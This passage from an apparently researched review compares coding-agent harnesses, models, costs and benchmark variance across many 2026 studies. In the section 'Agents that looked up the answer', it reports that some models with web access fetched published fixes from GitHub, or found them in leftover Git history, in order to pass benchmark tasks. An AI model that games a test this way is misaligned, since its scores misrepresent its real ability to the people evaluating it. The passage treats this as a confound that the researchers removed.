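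Models also wrote and checked the descriptions, and no human has reviewed them yet. A second model examined the disputed failures by running the code and attributed 795 of all 4,787 failures, about one in six, to tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. Removing a sixth of the failures would lower the rate from 4.6% to about 3.8% and raise the share of clean chains from 39% to about 46%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but failures would still compound to spoil more than half of the chains.

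On other benchmarks, agents also struggle to maintain a series of changes. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on 12 chains of upgrades from one release of a software package to the next, and they resolved an average of 44.8%.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and extend them in three to eight stages. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed all tests at 14.8% of the stages, and no model completed a whole program. Without the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.5 would have passed 28.1%. So in nearly half of the stages where its new features worked, it failed at least one test from an earlier stage.

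Orlanski and colleagues also measured how badly written the code was, separately from whether it worked. One of their measures, structural erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. They first give each function a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that is in functions with more than ten paths. If a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines (weight 160) and four functions with three paths and 25 lines each (weight 15 each), its erosion is 160 / 220, or 73%.

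Erosion increased during 77% of the runs in *SlopCodeBench*, and redundant or duplicated code increased during about as many. Instructions to write clean code reduced both at the start but did not slow their growth. In BOBA-Bench, agents built almost as well on their own correct code as on the developers'. The findings may be compatible, because BOBA-Bench started with human-written code and tested the next request after the agent had implemented at most 14, while the programs in *SlopCodeBench* had no human design to follow. Correct code may also get harder to change long before it causes an agent to fail a test.

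## How much the workflow matters next to the model

Developers build many of the practices described so far into the harness, and vendors advertise harnesses by their benchmark scores. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites Zhipu AI, which claims that its harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code when both run Zhipu's model. If better harnesses produce better software, a team can improve its results without waiting for a better model. But a published lead is useful to that team only if it is larger than chance would explain, also appears with the model the team uses, and is worth the cost.

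### An unchanged rerun as the control

Suppose one harness solves 24 of 45 tasks and another, with the same model, solves 21, a gap of almost 7 percentage points. Someone then reruns the first harness unchanged. It fails four tasks it solved before and solves one it had failed, so it also ends at 21. Because rerunning the same harness produced the same gap, the original comparison is no reason to prefer either one.

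An agent's benchmark score can change by several points from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several combinations of model and harness ten times each on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Scores varied even with the model's temperature set to zero, which in theory makes it give the same output every time. One combination still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Two runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and the agent may then try a different repair.

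*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that it takes about nine runs to detect a true gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Few harness comparisons include nearly that many runs.

### Seven models in three harnesses

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness matters more than rerunning the same one. They compared three harnesses that developers use. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and stops when the context window is full. Claude Code and OpenCode add compaction, much longer standing instructions, and tools for reading, searching and editing files.

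Seven models attempted the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that people had rated as taking at least an hour. The table shows how many tasks each model solved, with rerun results after the comma.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
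| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |

Each harness has the best average with two of the models, and two harnesses tie with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the first runs with HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent solved five more tasks than OpenCode, a lead of 11 points, but in the second runs all three harnesses solved 24 tasks.

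At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning them with nothing changed. Changing the model altered 26%. The harnesses also didn't seem to win particular tasks reliably. Liu and Han looked at 12 cases in which two harnesses' results on a task differed from each other in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven.

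With only 45 tasks, the experiment would miss a true difference of 13 points about half the time, so four of the models also attempted the 447 easier tasks in the benchmark.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
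| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

Across four models and three pairs of harnesses, the 90% margin of error rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction in eight of the twelve comparisons. Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least, but their average scores across the four models were 0.2 points apart.

A single run could still have been misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

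DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also worked on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and the results rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions with the same model, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Agents that looked up the answer

Internet access would have made this comparison unreliable. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, or 71%. They passed 96% of scored attempts when they fetched the fix and 71% when they never used the network. The Claude models fetched a fix in only four of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked all of the agent's network traffic except to the model and a local store of software packages.

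Blocking internet access doesn't always stop an agent from looking up the answers. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that some benchmark environments still contained the later fixes in their Git history. After they removed these, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points. Without such precautions, a harness with better search tools could score higher just because its agent finds the answer more often.

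### Two exceptions

Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on the easier tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. This gap is too large to be due to chance, and an earlier version of the OpenCode setup was also 6 to 7 points behind.

The most likely cause is a limit of 32,000 tokens on each model response. When Qwen reached this limit in the middle of its reasoning, OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. This ended 34 runs, 33 of which failed, mostly without changing any files. Claude Code had responses cut off in 52 runs, but it prompted the model to continue.

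Liu and Han tried two remedies on the affected tasks. Raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased the number of successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is encouraging but could be luck. They also gave OpenCode the prompt that Claude Code uses to make the model continue, and tested it on 41 tasks that OpenCode had failed. OpenCode solved these tasks 63% of the time with the prompt and 59% of the time when rerun without it, so the prompt may have made little difference.

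The other exception favours OpenCode. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20, an average difference of 14 percentage points. The result is less certain because it is the largest of 21 comparisons on a small set of tasks, and the same two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the easier tasks. Still, a developer who would have avoided OpenCode after reading only the Qwen results might have switched to it after reading only the DeepSeek results.

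### What the extra tokens buy

Costs differ more between harnesses than pass rates do, though again this depends on the model. With Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if the difference were real, each of the five extra successes would have cost about 25 yuan, compared with OpenCode's average of 1.36 yuan per solved task.

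Part of an agent's token use comes from the fixed text that the harness sends with every step, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The rest depends on how much history the harness keeps and how many steps the model takes. A harness that sends little fixed text can therefore use the most tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task and Claude Code took 104, and the longer history added more tokens than the shorter fixed text saved.

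In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models once each in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose.

The factor of 40 is hard to believe. It implies that Goose used only about 13,000 tokens per task over 18 turns, or little more than 700 per turn, which is less than mini-SWE-agent's standing text alone. The figure comes from Goose's own token counter, which probably leaves out most of the history that is sent again each turn. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counted all the tokens sent to and received from the model, and averaged 249,000 per task for Goose and 331,000 for OpenCode, a factor of 1.3. It used different tasks and models, but that can hardly explain so large a difference between the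 two factors.

The 8-point gap in Vats and Golev's experiment, which amounts to four tasks, could also be due to a turn limit rather than the quality of the harness. Goose failed eight tasks with that model because it reached its limit of 40 turns, while OpenCode had no turn limit.

Paying for a more expensive harness can still be worthwhile, but price isn't a reliable guide to performance. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 250 of 350 tasks in a harness called GenericAgent, for $12 in total, and 286 in Hermes Agent for $36. Each additional solved task cost about 67 cents. In ZeroClaw, the same model solved only 266 tasks for $99.

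### Why some studies find gaps above 20 points

The largest jump in a harness's score came mostly from changing how it was connected to the benchmark, not from better programming. Zheng and colleagues tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with two adapters. With the minimal adapter, the model had to write out its changes as a text patch. Small formatting mistakes made 69% of these patches impossible to apply, and OpenClaw scored 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark software produced the patch. OpenClaw then scored 71.2% with the same model. An earlier version of the study, which Liu and Han cite, reported scores of 19.1% and 73.4%. Comparing a badly connected harness with a well-connected one could therefore produce a gap of about 50 points that reflects the connections rather than the harnesses.

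Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses, all with the full adapter, on three models and averaged three runs of each. The gap between the best and worst harness was 10 points on two of the models and 24 on Qwen 3.6-flash, the weakest model. Differences this large across three runs of 350 tasks are not due to chance. Hermes Agent came first and GenericAgent last on all three models, so some rankings carry over between models. But Hermes beat OpenClaw by only about 2 points each time. Choosing a poor harness seems to lower scores much more than choosing the best harness over another good one raises them.

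Other large gaps occur when a model can't work properly in a particular harness. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, which cover office work as well as programming, the best and worst of seven harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart for nine of the ten models, but 39 points apart for Qwen3.8-27B. It scored between 58 and 65 in five harnesses, but only 34 in Nanobot and 26 in Goose.

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses*, shows how such a mismatch can arise. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b solved 66 of 413 tasks in Codex and two in mini-SWE-agent. mini-SWE-agent accepts a command only if it appears in the model's visible reply, and gpt-oss sometimes produced reasoning with no visible reply. Codex caused a different problem by instructing the model to edit files with a tool that was usually missing from the list of available tools. In a set of runs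 where the harness had rejected a request for this tool, gpt-oss repeated the request 91.5% of the time, compared with 7.7% for a small Qwen model.

Zarzycki also found that Qwen solved 100 tasks in one harness and 101 in another, but the outcome differed on 75 of the 411 tasks (18%). He takes this as a sign that each pairing of model and harness solves different tasks. That may be partly true, but rerunning the same setup changed 13% of outcomes on Liu and Han's hard set, so much of the 18% could be ordinary variation between runs.

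A very small context window can also produce a large gap, as it did in Lewis's experiment.

### The dispute over harness and model

Researchers disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), twelve models in the same harness were up to 16.8 points apart, while the same model in different harnesses varied by 4.9 to 7.2 points. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in two harnesses, and estimated that the model had 5.2 times the effect of the harness. By contrast, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a test in which changing the harness moved the pass rate by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved it by 2.5 to 5.0.

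These ratios depend mostly on which models and harnesses the researchers included. Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so the model was bound to matter a great deal. In Liu and Han's data, the model's effect also depends on which models are compared. In Claude Code, switching from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to Claude Opus 5.5 raises the share of hard tasks solved by 57 percentage points, while switching from Claude Opus 5, which solved 35 or 36 of them, raises it by about 2. A team should therefore upgrade a weak model before working on the rest of its setup, which is all it can improve once it has the best model.

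Both sides can agree that a score reflects both the model and the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models. In Zarzycki's experiment, Nemotron solved 88 tasks to Qwen's 62 in mini-SWE-agent, but only 79 to Qwen's 101 in SWE-agent.

### The simplest harness still has a loop

These studies compare an elaborate loop with a simple one, and none of them tested one-shot generation. Even mini-SWE-agent runs the model in a loop with a command line, which one-shot generation lacks. The results therefore don't show that workflow hardly matters or that developers might as well go back to one-shot generation.

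In the 2024 SWE-agent experiment, GPT-4 Turbo did much better with specially designed commands than with a plain command line. Current models seem to need such commands less. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that models that were good at using the command line solved more tasks at lower cost with it alone, while predefined tools helped those that were poor at it.

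Liu and Han also removed individual parts of Claude Code. With the full harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. It solved 36 and 37 when it had no file-editing tools and had to make changes through the command line. It solved 34 when it could edit files but not run commands, which fits the earlier finding that execution added little on this benchmark. With a year-old release of Claude Code, it also solved 34, at less than half the cost, mainly because that release didn't turn on the model's extended reasoning by default.

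Comparisons of harnesses also leave out most of what a team can add to a harness. For example, they don't vary whether a person answers the agent's questions or whether a critic checks its work. Adding a critic raised average pass rates in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Parts that a better model no longer needs

Harnesses tend to grow. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier (2026) ran 35 successive releases of one harness with the same model. The later releases used almost twice as many tokens and tool calls without a corresponding improvement in quality.

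Rajasekaran, the engineer behind Anthropic's game maker, tried to simplify his harness instead. He argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do by itself, and that these assumptions go out of date. He first removed many parts at once, but the results got worse and he couldn't tell which of the missing parts had mattered. After that he removed one part at a time.

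Claude Opus 4.6 replaced Opus 4.5 while he was doing this, and the result was the simpler harness that built the music program. The builder still worked coherently for more than two hours without stages. He kept the planner because without it the builder started coding straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. By his account, Opus 4.6 could reliably do many tasks that had required the evaluator with Opus 4.5, and using the evaluator on those tasks wasted money. The evaluator still found missing features in the hardest parts of a build.

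These are one engineer's judgements of a few programs, and he published no scores comparing builds with and without each part. His method is still sensible for other teams, particularly if they repeat each build a few times before deciding.

Anthropic argues that as better models make parts of the harness unnecessary, the useful designs move to harder tasks. A model that no longer needs help with a small application may need it with a large one that nobody could have attempted before.

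The usual benchmarks can't show how much the workflow matters, because the best models already solve nearly all the tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the easier tasks in Liu and Han's experiment. All three harnesses solved the same 358 of 391 tasks and failed the same 15, so they differed on only 18. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to faulty tasks. Shi and colleagues examined the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks and rejected about a third as broken. Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks left more room for differences, and the three harnesses still finished within two tasks of each other, but these tasks are also repairs to existing projects rather than large builds.

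*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for Anthropic's view. The study ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On bug reports from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the advantage was 0.6 points.

On ProgramBench, where the agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, the pattern was the opposite, and only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Across all 200 tasks with Qwen3.7-Max, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points and Claude Code beat it by 9.5. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the leads were 7.3 and 7.6 points. The agents had at most 300 steps instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, which may have held back mini-SWE-agent, since it usually runs one command per step. But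 its average run with Qwen took only 104 steps, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A more elaborate harness doesn't always help on long builds. On the 20-request chains in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the alternatives to the simpler mini-SWE-agent did clearly worse in five of twelve comparisons and clearly better in none.

Which parts a workflow has may matter more than how many it has. Hu and colleagues tested five kinds of addition to mini-SWE-agent separately. Tools for reading and editing files raised the ProgramBench score by 3.5 to 4.6 points. Separate sessions for specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 4.5 to 5.9 points. General-purpose helper sessions lowered the score. Shortening the history also lowered it, by 3.9 to 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost requirements it still needed.

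The parts that helped also changed how the agents studied the original program. When Qwen3.7-Max used mini-SWE-agent to recreate `jq`, a tool for processing structured data, it ran the original 133 times but still missed much of its behavior, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With all the parts added, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. On a calendar program, it ran the original only three times in mini-SWE-agent before it started writing and passed 62% of the tests, compared with 75% after 45 runs in the fuller harness.
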